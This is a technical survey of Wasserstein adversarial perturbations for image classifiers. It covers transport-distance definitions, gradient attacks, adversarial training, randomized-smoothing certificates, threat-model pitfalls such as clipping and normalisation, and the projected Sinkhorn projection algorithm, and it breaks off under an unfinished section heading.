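# Wasserstein adversarial robustness: attacks that move an image's mass and certificates against them

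## Perturbing an image by moving its mass

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda". An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the picture that makes the classifier return the wrong label. A Wasserstein adversarial perturbation does this by moving pixel intensity around within the picture, like sand in a tray, without changing the total. Its size is the amount of intensity moved times the distance it travels. Research on the subject involves finding these perturbations for a given classifier and proving that none exist below a certain size.

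### Adversarial examples and limits on pixel changes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose another label, and searched for the smallest pixel change that would make the network return that label. They succeeded for every network and image they tried, and the changes were barely visible. One set of their pictures shows unrelated objects that a network labelled "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on an intensity scale from 0 to 1.

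Random noise does far less damage than tailored distortions. On handwritten digits, tailored distortions of about 0.06 reduced two small models to 0% accuracy. Gaussian noise some sixteen times larger made the digits barely readable, yet 51% of them were still classified correctly. The harm therefore depends much more on how the change is chosen than on its size. The problem has persisted since the networks of 2013, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

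Testing a classifier against small changes to an image requires a rule for what counts as small. The usual rule limits an lp norm of the pixel-by-pixel differences between the altered image and the original. The l∞ norm is the largest difference in absolute value, the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, and the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for the l∞ limit based on how digital images are stored. A typical image keeps 8 bits per pixel and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision.

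They also showed how much an attacker can do under such a limit. Their attack uses the gradient of the loss to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then changes every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the changes all push the output the same way and shift it by about εmn, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though the l∞ limit stays the same.

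An lp norm treats an image as a list of numbers and ignores where the pixels are. Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way leaves the lp distance between them unchanged. A picture shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same to a person, but its lp distance from the original is large because the pixel values change completely at every sharp edge. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a critique of provable defences, that guarantees in lp terms are unlikely to cover an attack that rotates or shifts the image.

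### Measuring a change by how far the mass travels

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed measuring perturbations by Wasserstein distance instead, and illustrated the idea by changing a six-pixel image in two ways. The first change shifts the whole pattern one pixel to the right. Each pixel's value changes by the maximum possible amount, so the l∞ distance is large, but the intensity moves only one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is small. The second change makes every pixel a little greyer. The l∞ distance is small because no pixel changes by much, but the Wasserstein distance is large because intensity from the left has to move halfway across the image to produce the even grey.

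If an image's intensities sum to 1 and nothing falls off the edge, moving the whole image one pixel sideways gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1. The main experiment of Wong and colleagues used a limit of 0.1, enough to move a tenth of the intensity by one pixel. They present the distance as one that naturally covers translations, rotations and scaling. It does cover these kinds of change, but a limit of 0.1 is too small to allow even a one-pixel shift of the whole image, so a classifier that withstands every attack within that limit may still fail when the camera moves slightly.

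The two distances also produce perturbations that look different. On a handwritten digit, the l∞ attack speckles the whole image, including the empty background, while the Wasserstein attack stays close to the strokes. This is because an empty pixel has no mass to move, and filling one far from any ink adds a lot to the Wasserstein distance.

### The definition of the distance

Mass is the non-negative quantity at each location. For an image, it is pixel intensity, usually scaled to sum to 1. We number the pixels from 1 to n and write xᵢ for the mass at pixel i in the original image and x′ⱼ for the mass at pixel j in the altered image.

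The definition needs two tables. The cost matrix C lists the cost Cᵢⱼ of moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j. For the distance called W1, that cost is simply the ground distance, meaning the distance between the two pixel positions. One can count it in steps along the grid (L1 ground distance) or in a straight line (L2 ground distance). The capital L refers to distances between positions, while the lower-case l of the lp norms refers to changes in pixel values; the two are easy to confuse. The transport plan Π lists how much mass Πᵢⱼ actually goes from pixel i to pixel j, including the mass Πᵢᵢ that stays where it is. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan that turns one image into the other:

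W1(x, x′) = minimum over Π of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

subject to Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and

- Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every pixel i,
- Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = x′ⱼ for every pixel j.

The two sums are the marginal constraints. The first requires all the mass at each pixel of the original to go somewhere, possibly to the same pixel. The second requires the mass arriving at each pixel to equal what the altered image holds there. Both can hold only if the two images have the same total mass. Because the cost and the constraints are linear in Π, this is a linear program. Exact methods exist for such problems, but this one is large. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so its transport plan has 614,656 entries.

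Three pixels in a row are enough to see how it works. Start from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), with neighbouring pixels one unit apart, and move 0.1 from the first pixel to the second. The new image is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and the plan looks like this:

| | to pixel 1 | to pixel 2 | to pixel 3 | row sum (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from pixel 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| from pixel 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| from pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
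| column sum (altered) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Only the entry 0.1 lies off the diagonal, and it travels one step, so the cost is 0.1. Other plans reach the same image, such as sending 0.2 from the first pixel to the second and 0.1 back, at a cost of 0.3. The definition takes the minimum cost over all plans, so this extra movement does not add to the distance.

Moving the 0.1 from the first pixel to the third instead gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The mass travels two steps, so the cost is 0.2. (Moving 0.1 from the first pixel to the second and another 0.1 from the second to the third costs the same, so the cheapest plan need not be unique.) Whether the 0.1 moves one step or two, one pixel loses 0.1 and another gains 0.1, so the pixelwise l1 change is 0.2 and the l∞ change is 0.1. W1, however, is twice as large for the two-step move.

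For mass along a line, the Wasserstein distance can be found without the linear program by taking running totals of both inputs and adding up the absolute differences between them. Levine and Feizi (2019) use this shortcut to explain their method in *Wasserstein Smoothing*. The original has running totals 0.5, 0.8 and 1. After the short move they are 0.4, 0.8 and 1, a total difference of 0.1. After the long move they are 0.4, 0.7 and 1, a total difference of 0.2. Each difference between running totals is the net mass that crosses the boundary between two neighbouring pixels. A two-dimensional image has no such shortcut, because mass can take many routes around a grid.

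The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around an image is the set of all inputs within Wasserstein distance ε of it. An attacker who may use any point in that ball has a budget of ε. A budget of 0.1 allows moving 10% of the mass by one pixel, 5% of it by two, or any combination in which mass times distance adds up to 0.1. The ground distance matters when comparing budgets, because a move to a diagonally adjacent pixel has length √2 under L2 and 2 under L1. Wong and colleagues ran their main experiments with L2, while the proof of Levine and Feizi uses L1.

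A Wasserstein adversarial perturbation moves the mass inside one input, but the same formula is also used for shifts of a whole data distribution. *Ignition Phase* (2025) gives the general definition, in which W1 is the least cost of transporting one probability distribution to another in any space that has a distance. A location in that space can be a whole labelled image, and its mass is then the share of the dataset at that image. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the formula in this second sense.

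### Searching for a perturbation, and training against it

Projected gradient descent is the standard way to search any allowed set for a harmful input. It starts at the original image or a random point near it, computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, and takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. (This is descent on the negative of the loss.) If the step lands outside the allowed set, the method projects the result onto the set by replacing it with the closest point inside. It then repeats the process from the new point. For an l∞ limit, the projection just cuts back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. Projecting onto a Wasserstein ball requires solving an optimisation problem, and even checking whether a point lies inside the ball requires solving another.

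To test the gradient search, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their evidence concerns l∞ limits and does not guarantee similar results on a Wasserstein ball, particularly when the projection is only approximate.

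Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst allowed version of each image. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, with y the correct label and L the loss, the problem is

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed x′ of L(θ, x′, y) ].

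In practice, each training step attacks the current network and then updates θ using the attacked images as training data. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used their one-step attack, cut a network's error under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used the stronger iterated attack and reported an accuracy under attack of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This training takes more computing time because every step includes a whole attack, so a slow projection slows every step. The minimisation also covers only one allowed set and gives no assurance about perturbations outside it.

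### What an attack can establish and what a certificate can

A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust on that image at that budget. When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so a classifier's adversarial accuracy, the share of test images it still gets right after an attack, is an upper bound on its true robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount how stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed effective.

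A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within some radius of a given image changes the classifier's answer. Most practical methods are conservative, so they may certify a smaller radius than the true one, or none at all. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is therefore a lower bound on true robustness. If an attack at a given radius leaves 70% of images correctly classified and 40% are certified, true robustness lies between 40% and 70%, and narrowing that range requires a better attack or a better proof.

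Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of class but does not show whether the present class is right. A useless classifier that gives every input the same label with the same score would receive a certificate everywhere. An image that somebody has already tampered with can also receive one. This problem does not show in the laboratory, where researchers know the true labels and count only correct answers, but those labels are not available when the classifier is in use.

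### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is one of the main ways to obtain a certificate. It turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier with a provable radius. In the version that Cohen and colleagues describe, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them, and returns the most common answer.

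The guarantee comes from the noise and has almost nothing to do with the classifier. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud of possible inputs, and the noisy copies of a slightly different image form a cloud of the same shape with a slightly shifted centre. If the shift is small compared with the spread of the noise, the two clouds overlap almost entirely. Any fixed set of inputs, including the set that the base classifier labels "panda", then contains nearly the same share of each cloud. The vote share for "panda" therefore changes only gradually as the centre moves, even if the base classifier's labels vary erratically from one pixel pattern to the next.

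For Gaussian noise the bound is exact. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p the vote share of the winning class, and d the l2 distance by which an attacker moves the image. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The new share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

A class with 80% of the vote keeps at least 63% after a move of σ/2, and it cannot fall to one half until the move reaches 0.84σ. With 99% of the vote, this certified radius rises to 2.33σ. If the runner-up's share is also known, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the top two classes. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for any longer move there is some base classifier with the same shares for which the answer changes.

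Adding more noise increases the certified radius for a given vote share, but it also obscures the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their 2019 smoothed classifiers were both correct and certified on 49% of images at an l2 radius of 0.5 and on 12% at a radius of 3.

The proof assumes the true vote shares, which nobody can compute for a neural network, so they have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on that class's true share with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it reports a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is wrong. Sampling also limits the radius, because no finite sample can show that the true share is 100%. Even if every copy gets the same label,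 certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes roughly 100,000 copies.

The count has to include all the noisy copies, even those the system discards. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) considers a system that discards nine copies out of ten, for instance because the classifier was unsure about them. If 90% of the remaining copies get the same label, the probability that a copy both survives and gets that label is only 0.09, and the proof applies to this number. Using 0.9 instead can certify a region in which the answer does change. The paper finds such failures both in theory and in a released filter. The ordinary formula remains valid if the retained inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

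Randomized smoothing also works with noise that isn't Gaussian. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the general method, which is to choose a noise distribution, measure how far apart two such distributions are when their centres differ, and derive from that how much a vote share can change. The perturbations that the certificate covers depend on the kind of noise. Gaussian noise on the pixels gives a radius in l2 distance, which compares images pixel by pixel and ignores where mass goes. Levine and Feizi get a radius in Wasserstein distance by adding the noise to the flow of mass between adjacent pixels.

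## Stating which perturbations are allowed

A limit on Wasserstein distance only partly determines which images an attacker may use. A tester must also decide whether brightness may change, what values a pixel may take, how to measure the distance between pixels, how far intensity may move and whether it may pass between colour channels. Security researchers call the resulting set of allowed images a threat model. Published work differs on several of these choices, so the same distance limit ε can describe quite different sets.

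### Normalisation and equal total mass

The Wasserstein distance requires two images to have the same pixel total, but images differ in brightness, so Wong and colleagues divided each image by the sum of its pixels and limited the distance between the normalised images. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* that this leaves brightness unrestricted. For example, halving every pixel doesn't change the normalised image, so the measured distance is 0.

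They demonstrated the problem with an attack that needs no gradient or search and simply divides every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30. The model that Wong and colleagues had trained to withstand Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed images, all of which were at distance 0 from the originals. A white pixel drops from 1 to about 0.03, or roughly 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the digit is nearly black and any ordinary l∞ limit would rule the image out.

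This result exposes a gap in the definition but provides little evidence of how well the model resists moving mass. The attack algorithm of Wong and colleagues does not exploit the gap, because it scales each perturbed image back to the original's total. A classifier that normalised its own inputs would also be unaffected, since the bright and dim images would be identical after normalisation. Under the definition as written, however, the dimmed digits count as successful attacks with a budget of zero.

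Hu and colleagues fix this by requiring the perturbed image to have the same total mass as the original. This also restores a basic property of a distance, that only identical images are at distance 0. But real changes in lighting or exposure now fall outside the threat model, so a tester who cares about them has to test them separately.

### The pixel range, and why clipping is unsafe

A stored image cannot hold a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. With black at 0 and white at 1, Hu and colleagues combine all the requirements in what they call the constrained Wasserstein ball:

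B(x, ε) = { x′ : W(x, x′) ≤ ε, ‖x′‖₁ = ‖x‖₁, and 0 ≤ x′ⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel j }

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the pixel values, which is the total mass. A valid attack has to end inside this set.

After normalisation, the upper limit on pixel values becomes a limit of 1/‖x‖₁ on the share of mass that one pixel can hold. In a digit whose pixels add up to 100, no pixel may hold more than 1% of the mass. A white pixel is already at this limit, so it can take in new mass only if it gives up at least as much.

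Attacks under lp limits keep pixels in range by clipping, which replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below 0 with 0. Clipping cannot increase the perturbation's lp norm, because each original pixel lies between 0 and 1, so clipping an altered value only moves it closer to the original.

Clipping an image after a Wasserstein attack removes mass. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) note in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that this leaves the Wasserstein distance undefined, because the two images no longer have the same total mass. Rescaling the clipped image restores the total, but it adds a little mass to every nonzero pixel, possibly far from where clipping removed it.

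For example, in a row of five pixels, the attacker moves 0.3 units of mass from the first pixel to the second, which raises the second to 1.2. The table gives each distance as the fraction of the total mass moved times the number of pixels it travels.

| Stage | Pixel values | Total | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| After the move | 0.2, 1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
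| After clipping | 0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.8 | undefined |
| After rescaling | 0.22, 1.11, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22 | 2.0 | 0.21 |

The move gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.3/2 = 0.15. Suppose this is the whole budget. Clipping removes 0.2 of mass from the second pixel. Rescaling then multiplies every pixel by 2/1.8, so some of the lost mass reappears at the third, fourth and fifth pixels. This counts as moving mass there, and the distance rises to 0.21, which is 37% over budget. Rescaling also pushes the second pixel above 1 again, which breaks the range rule. A valid attack with the same budget could move 0.1 from the first pixel to the second and 0.1 from the first to the third, giving (0.3, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). This removes only 0.2 from the first pixel, compared with 0.3 in the invalid attack.

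How often clipping pushes an image out of the ball depends on the strength of the attack. According to Hu and colleagues, the attack of Wong and colleagues often used less than half of its budget, so its images rarely left the ball even after clipping. When Hu and colleagues clipped the results of stronger attacks, which reach the edge of the ball, the images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. The flaw therefore had little effect on the earlier results, but it would have made any comparison that included a stronger attack unreliable. Both Hu's and Wu's groups wrote algorithms that enforce the pixel range without clipping away mass.

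Numerical algorithms meet the rules only approximately, so the statement of a threat model should include a tolerance. Hu and colleagues let an attack finish once its result is over budget by no more than 1% of ε and its normalised total is within 0.01 of 1. This tolerance on the total is loose for small budgets, such as the 0.001 to 0.005 that Wu and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, because moving 1% of the mass by one pixel already gives a distance of 0.01. The safest check is to confirm the total and range of the final image, after any clipping or rounding, and compute its distance from the original with an exact linear-programming solver. Wu and colleagues ran this kind of check on random test vectors with 400 entries.

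### How a broken rule affects attacks and certificates

An attack overstates how vulnerable a classifier is if some of its successes use images that the threat model forbids. Wu and colleagues measured the effect of enforcing the pixel range by running their strongest attack with and without a final step that brings the pixels back into range while keeping the image within budget. With ε = 0.1, an MNIST model classified 42.6% of the images correctly when the attack ignored the range and 63.4% when it stayed within it. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.001, the figures were 25.9% and 30.3%. Wu and colleagues attribute the large gap on MNIST to its many white pixels, which have no room for more mass.

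The rule itself may not explain the whole gap. The correction came only after the search ended, and a search that stayed within the range throughout might find valid attacks that this one missed. So the 63.4%, unlike the 42.6%, is an upper bound on the model's robustness to valid attacks.

Certificates err in the opposite direction. Levine and Feizi's theorem covers every image that has the same total mass as the original and lies within the certified radius, including images that no screen could show because a pixel exceeds the maximum of the original's brightness scale. The guarantee holds for valid images, since they are a subset. But the proof must also cover attacks that cannot happen, so the certified radius may be smaller than necessary.

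A certificate fails to protect when its ball leaves out images that an attacker can use. A certificate that assumes equal total mass gives no protection against dimming, however large its radius. If an attack leaves out permitted images, any adversarial example it finds is still valid, but its failure to find one is weaker evidence that the classifier is robust.

### Ground distance and exponent

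The cost matrix depends on an exponent p as well as the ground distance d, and moving one unit of mass costs d^p. Levine and Feizi warn against confusing the exponent with the ground distance, because "1-Wasserstein" and "2-Wasserstein" refer to the exponent, and either can be used with either ground distance.

A larger exponent p penalises long moves more heavily. With p = 1, moving 0.1 of the mass by three pixels counts the same as moving 0.3 of it by one pixel. With p = 2, the long move counts as 0.1 × 3² = 0.9, while the short one still counts as 0.3.

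Papers also differ on whether the distance is the lowest total cost or its p-th root. Hu and colleagues take the root, while Levine and Feizi do not. This makes no difference for p = 1, which the main results on attacks and certificates use. For p = 2, moving a tenth of the mass by one pixel gives a distance of 0.32 with the root and 0.1 without it, so a budget is ambiguous unless the paper gives the formula.

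The choice between L1 and L2 changes the distance by a limited amount. For any move on the grid, the straight-line length is at most the number of steps, and the number of steps is at most √2 times the straight-line length. The same inequalities hold for the cheapest plans, so

W1 with L2 ≤ W1 with L1 ≤ √2 × (W1 with L2).

The two distances agree if each unit of mass moves along a single row or column, and differ most, by a factor of √2, if all mass moves diagonally. Levine and Feizi need L1 because their proof builds every move out of steps between adjacent pixels. To compare their certificates with attacks that use L2, they divide the radius by √2. A certified radius of 0.1 for L1 guarantees a radius ρ2 of at least 0.0707 for L2. Using 0.1 for L2 as well would overstate the guaranteed radius by about 41%.

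### Transport between colour channels

A colour image stores separate red, green and blue values for each pixel. The attacks of Wong, Hu and Wu move mass only within a channel, so red intensity can move to a neighbouring pixel but cannot turn into green. Hu and colleagues give the practical reason that this keeps the problem two-dimensional. Colours can still change locally, for instance when red moves away from an edge and green stays, but the total of each colour in the image does not change.

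For colour images, the equal-mass rule has to apply to each channel separately. The constrained ball above requires only that the whole image keep its total, while Hu and colleagues normalise each channel separately before measuring distance. Taken literally, these two conditions allow a colour version of the dimming problem. Suppose the three channels have equal mass, and an attacker halves every red value and multiplies every green value by 1.5 without pushing any above 1. The image's total and the pattern within each channel stay the same, so the distance is 0, but the picture has turned visibly green. If mass cannot move between channels, each channel must keep its total, and Levine and Feizi state that requirement explicitly in their proof for colour images.

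Papers combine the three channel distances in different ways. Write D_K for the Wasserstein distance within channel K after normalising that channel to 1, and s_K for the channel's share of the image's total mass. The two definitions are

- Hu and colleagues: D_R + D_G + D_B,
- Levine and Feizi: s_R·D_R + s_G·D_G + s_B·D_B.

The weighted sum is the share of the image's mass that moves, times the distance it moves. If the three channels have equal mass, each holds one third of the total, so the unweighted sum is three times the weighted sum. If a channel holds 10% of the mass, the unweighted sum counts movement within it at ten times the weighted value.

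The distances Hu and colleagues report seem inconsistent with their formula. They shifted CIFAR-10 images by 20% of the width, a little over six pixels, and found an average distance of 3.7. Even for a uniformly grey image with a black strip entering at one side, this shift gives a distance of about 3 in each channel, so an unweighted sum over three channels should come to 9 or more. The reported value fits a distance normalised over the whole image. Anyone reusing their CIFAR-10 figures would need to check the code to see which normalisation produced them.

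### Local transport

Wong and colleagues keep the transport plan manageable by letting mass move only within a small window around its origin. With a 5×5 window, each pixel can send mass to at most 25 pixels, including itself, and the plan for an MNIST digit shrinks from 614,656 entries to fewer than 20,000. A colour photograph of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and Wu and colleagues note that its full plan, with billions of entries, exceeds the memory of most graphics processors. A 5×5 window reduces the plan to fewer than four million entries.

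Wu and colleagues point out that any adversarial image found under local transport is also valid under the original threat model, since the restriction only removes options from the attacker. However, it also makes a failed attack less informative. A budget of 0.1 permits moving 1% of the mass by ten pixels, but an attack confined to a 5×5 window can't move mass that far. Levine and Feizi's certificate has no window, so it covers such a move.

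The window also limits which familiar distortions the attack can imitate. In a 5×5 window, mass can travel at most two pixels in each direction, so the attack can reproduce translations of at most two pixels, as Hu and colleagues observe. Running the attack for more steps does not extend this range, because every transport plan starts from the original image and not from the result of the previous step. The longest move, to a corner of the window, has a straight-line length of 2√2 (about 2.8), so raising the budget above that allows no additional plans.

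Hu and colleagues shifted MNIST digits by 5%, 10% and 20% of the image's width and found average distances of 1.0, 2.2 and 4.2. A 5×5 window cannot produce the 20% shift at any budget. A rotation by 5 degrees gave an average distance of 0.5, five times the budget of 0.1 in the main experiment of Wong and colleagues. A threat model that includes such distortions therefore needs both a wider window and a much larger ε.

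### Letting mass appear and disappear

Equal total mass is a strict rule, and the alternative is to let an attacker create or destroy mass at a price. Mathematicians call this unbalanced transport. In a simple version, λ is the price of creating or destroying one unit of mass, and the distance becomes

minimum over Π ≥ 0 of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + λ Σᵢ |xᵢ − Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ| + λ Σⱼ |x′ⱼ − Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ|.

The second term penalizes mass in the original that is not moved to the altered image, and the third penalizes mass in the altered image that did not come from the original. Both images are divided by the original's total mass, so the original sums to 1 and any difference in brightness between the two remains.

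Dividing an image by 30 destroys 29/30 of its mass, so with λ = 1 it now incurs a penalty of 0.97, far above a budget of 0.1. Dimming the image by 5% incurs a penalty of 0.05, which leaves the attacker 0.05 for moving mass. A threat model of this kind can include mild changes in exposure, which the constrained ball excludes.

The penalty λ also affects how mass moves. An attacker can destroy mass at one pixel and create it at another for a penalty of 2λ per unit, whatever the distance between them, so an optimal plan never moves mass further than 2λ. With λ = 1 and a budget of 0.1, an attacker could relocate 5% of the mass to any part of the image. If λ is below one half, replacing mass incurs a smaller penalty than moving it by even one pixel. The transport distance is then λ times the pixelwise l1 change, and pixel positions no longer matter. A very large λ restores the equal-mass rule.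 Any budget for unbalanced transport therefore has to be stated with its λ.

Existing certificates would not carry over to attacks that create or destroy mass. Levine and Feizi describe each change as a flow between adjacent pixels, which moves mass from one to the other and so cannot alter the total. One could add a reservoir, connected to every pixel by a link of length λ, and treat creation as flow out of it and destruction as flow into it. The noise would then have to include those links, so the noisy copies would vary in total brightness as well as in the arrangement of mass.

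### Converting budgets between papers

The most convenient unit for comparing budgets is the share of the image's total mass that moves, times the distance it moves in pixels. Wu and colleagues use this unit, setting the budget in raw intensity to ε times the sum of all pixel values. For a digit whose pixel values sum to 100, ε = 0.1 allows 10 units of intensity to move by one pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image whose 3,072 values average 0.5, ε = 0.005 allows about 7.7 units to move by one pixel.

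Hu and colleagues report their results in terms of ε times the number of pixels, which is the number of pixels of average brightness that may move by one step. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, a reported value of 100 means ε = 0.128. For CIFAR-10, the paper does not specify whether the number of pixels is the 1,024 positions in the image or the 3,072 colour values.

The released code suggests that ε should be multiplied by 3,072 rather than 1,024. Its instructions (Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2020, *improved_wasserstein*) show a sample run in which 59.8% of the images are still classified correctly at ε = 0.005. The paper reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 76%, 68% and 58% for the model of Wong and colleagues at products of 5, 10 and 20. Multiplying 0.005 by 3,072 gives about 15, where an accuracy of about 60% fits, while multiplying it by 1,024 gives about 5, where the accuracy should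 be 76%. The instructions do not name the model in the sample run, so this comparison alone is not conclusive.

The default settings are a second clue. The CIFAR-10 script, *attack_cifar_baseline.py*, starts at ε = 0.001 and has settings to raise it by 0.001 at each of 400 steps, which would take it to about 0.4. The paper reports results up to a product of 1,000. With 3,072 values, a product of 1,000 means ε = 0.33, which is within the script's range, but with 1,024 positions it would mean ε = 0.98.

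The table converts each convention to the common unit, with L2 ground distance and p = 1.

| Where the number comes from | What it measures | How to convert it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, ε | share of the whole image's mass × distance, L2 | no change | 0.005 stays 0.005 |
| Hu and colleagues, formula for colour images | distances of separately normalised channels, added up | divide by 3 if the channels have equal mass; otherwise weight each channel by its share | 0.03 becomes 0.01 |
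| Hu and colleagues, MNIST results | ε × 784 | divide by 784 | 100 becomes 0.128 |
| Hu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 results | ε × pixel count, probably 3,072 | divide by 3,072 | 100 becomes 0.033 (0.098 if the count is 1,024) |
| Levine and Feizi, radius ρ in the theorem | share of mass × distance, L1 | divide by √2 | 0.1 becomes 0.071 |
| Levine and Feizi, radii in the experiments | ρ2, already converted to L2 | no change | 0.01 stays 0.01 |

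## Computing an attack that stays within the budget

Projected gradient descent has to bring the image back into the Wasserstein ball after each step, and this projection is a large optimisation problem. Three groups published methods for handling it in 2019 and 2020. Wong's group solved the problem approximately, Hu's group modified that method to keep pixel values within the valid range, and Wu's group replaced it with two algorithms that search over transport plans instead of images.

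### Why the projection is expensive

Let x be the original image scaled to sum to 1, w the image after a gradient step, and z the closest image to w inside the ball. Finding z means solving

minimise over z and Π ≥ 0: ½ Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)²

subject to

- Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every pixel i,
- Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ = zⱼ for every pixel j,
- Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ε.

The image z has n unknown values, but the budget constraint applies to the transport plan Π, which has n². Moving mass to one pixel leaves less of the budget for the others, so an attacker cannot clip each pixel separately, as an l∞ limit would allow, and no simple formula gives z.

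General-purpose solvers can compute the projection, but they are far too slow for an attack that needs a new projection after every gradient step. Wong and colleagues allowed up to 400 steps per image on CIFAR-10. All the algorithms below therefore use local transport, which reduces the plan from n² entries to about nk² for a k×k window.

### Projected Sinkhorn

Wong and colleagues made the problem easier by adding a term to the quantity being minimised:

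½ Σⱼ (wⱼ − zⱼ)² + γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ.

The new sum is the negative of the plan's entropy, and it is lowest when the plan spreads mass evenly. The constant γ sets how much this counts. (The paper writes 1/λ for γ.) In exchange for this distortion, the solution takes a simple form. Give each constraint a price: αᵢ for the mass leaving pixel i, βⱼ for the mass arriving at pixel j, and ψ ≥ 0 for the transport cost. The best plan and image for the new problem are then

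Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · Kᵢⱼ · exp(βⱼ), with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1), and

zⱼ = wⱼ − γβⱼ.

This leaves 2n + 1 unknown prices in place of n² plan entries. The right prices are the ones that maximise the dual function

g(α, β, ψ) = Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ βⱼwⱼ − (γ/2) Σⱼ βⱼ² − ψε − Σᵢⱼ exp(αᵢ) Kᵢⱼ exp(βⱼ).

The algorithm starts with every αᵢ and βⱼ at log(1/n) and ψ at 1, then improves one group of prices at a time:

1. Set αᵢ = log xᵢ − log Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ exp(βⱼ). This rescales row i of the plan so that it adds up to xᵢ.
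2. Set βⱼ = wⱼ/γ − W( (1/γ) exp(wⱼ/γ) Σᵢ exp(αᵢ) Kᵢⱼ ). This makes column j add up to zⱼ. Here W is the Lambert function, the inverse of t·exp(t), which comes in because βⱼ appears in its equation both alone and inside an exponential.
3. Add (Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε) / Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ² to ψ. This is one Newton step. It raises the price of transport if the plan is over budget and lowers it if some budget is left. If ψ would become negative, the algorithm halves the step until it does not.

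The algorithm repeats the updates until the dual variables converge, then returns z. Implementations should follow the paper's pseudo-code, because the formulas in the main text omit log xᵢ from the first update and the constant −1 from the third.

The first two updates closely resemble the Sinkhorn iteration, a standard method for approximating Wasserstein distances by alternately rescaling rows and columns. One round takes time proportional to n², or nk² with local transport. On CIFAR-10 with a 5×5 window, Wong and colleagues needed 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each to project a batch of 100 images on a Titan X graphics card. At 400 gradient steps per image, the projections for the 10,000 test images could take seven to nine hours.

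The entropy term leaves the constraints unchanged, as Wong and colleagues point out, so the projected image is still within budget. However, it is not the closest such image to w.

### How far the approximate projection misses

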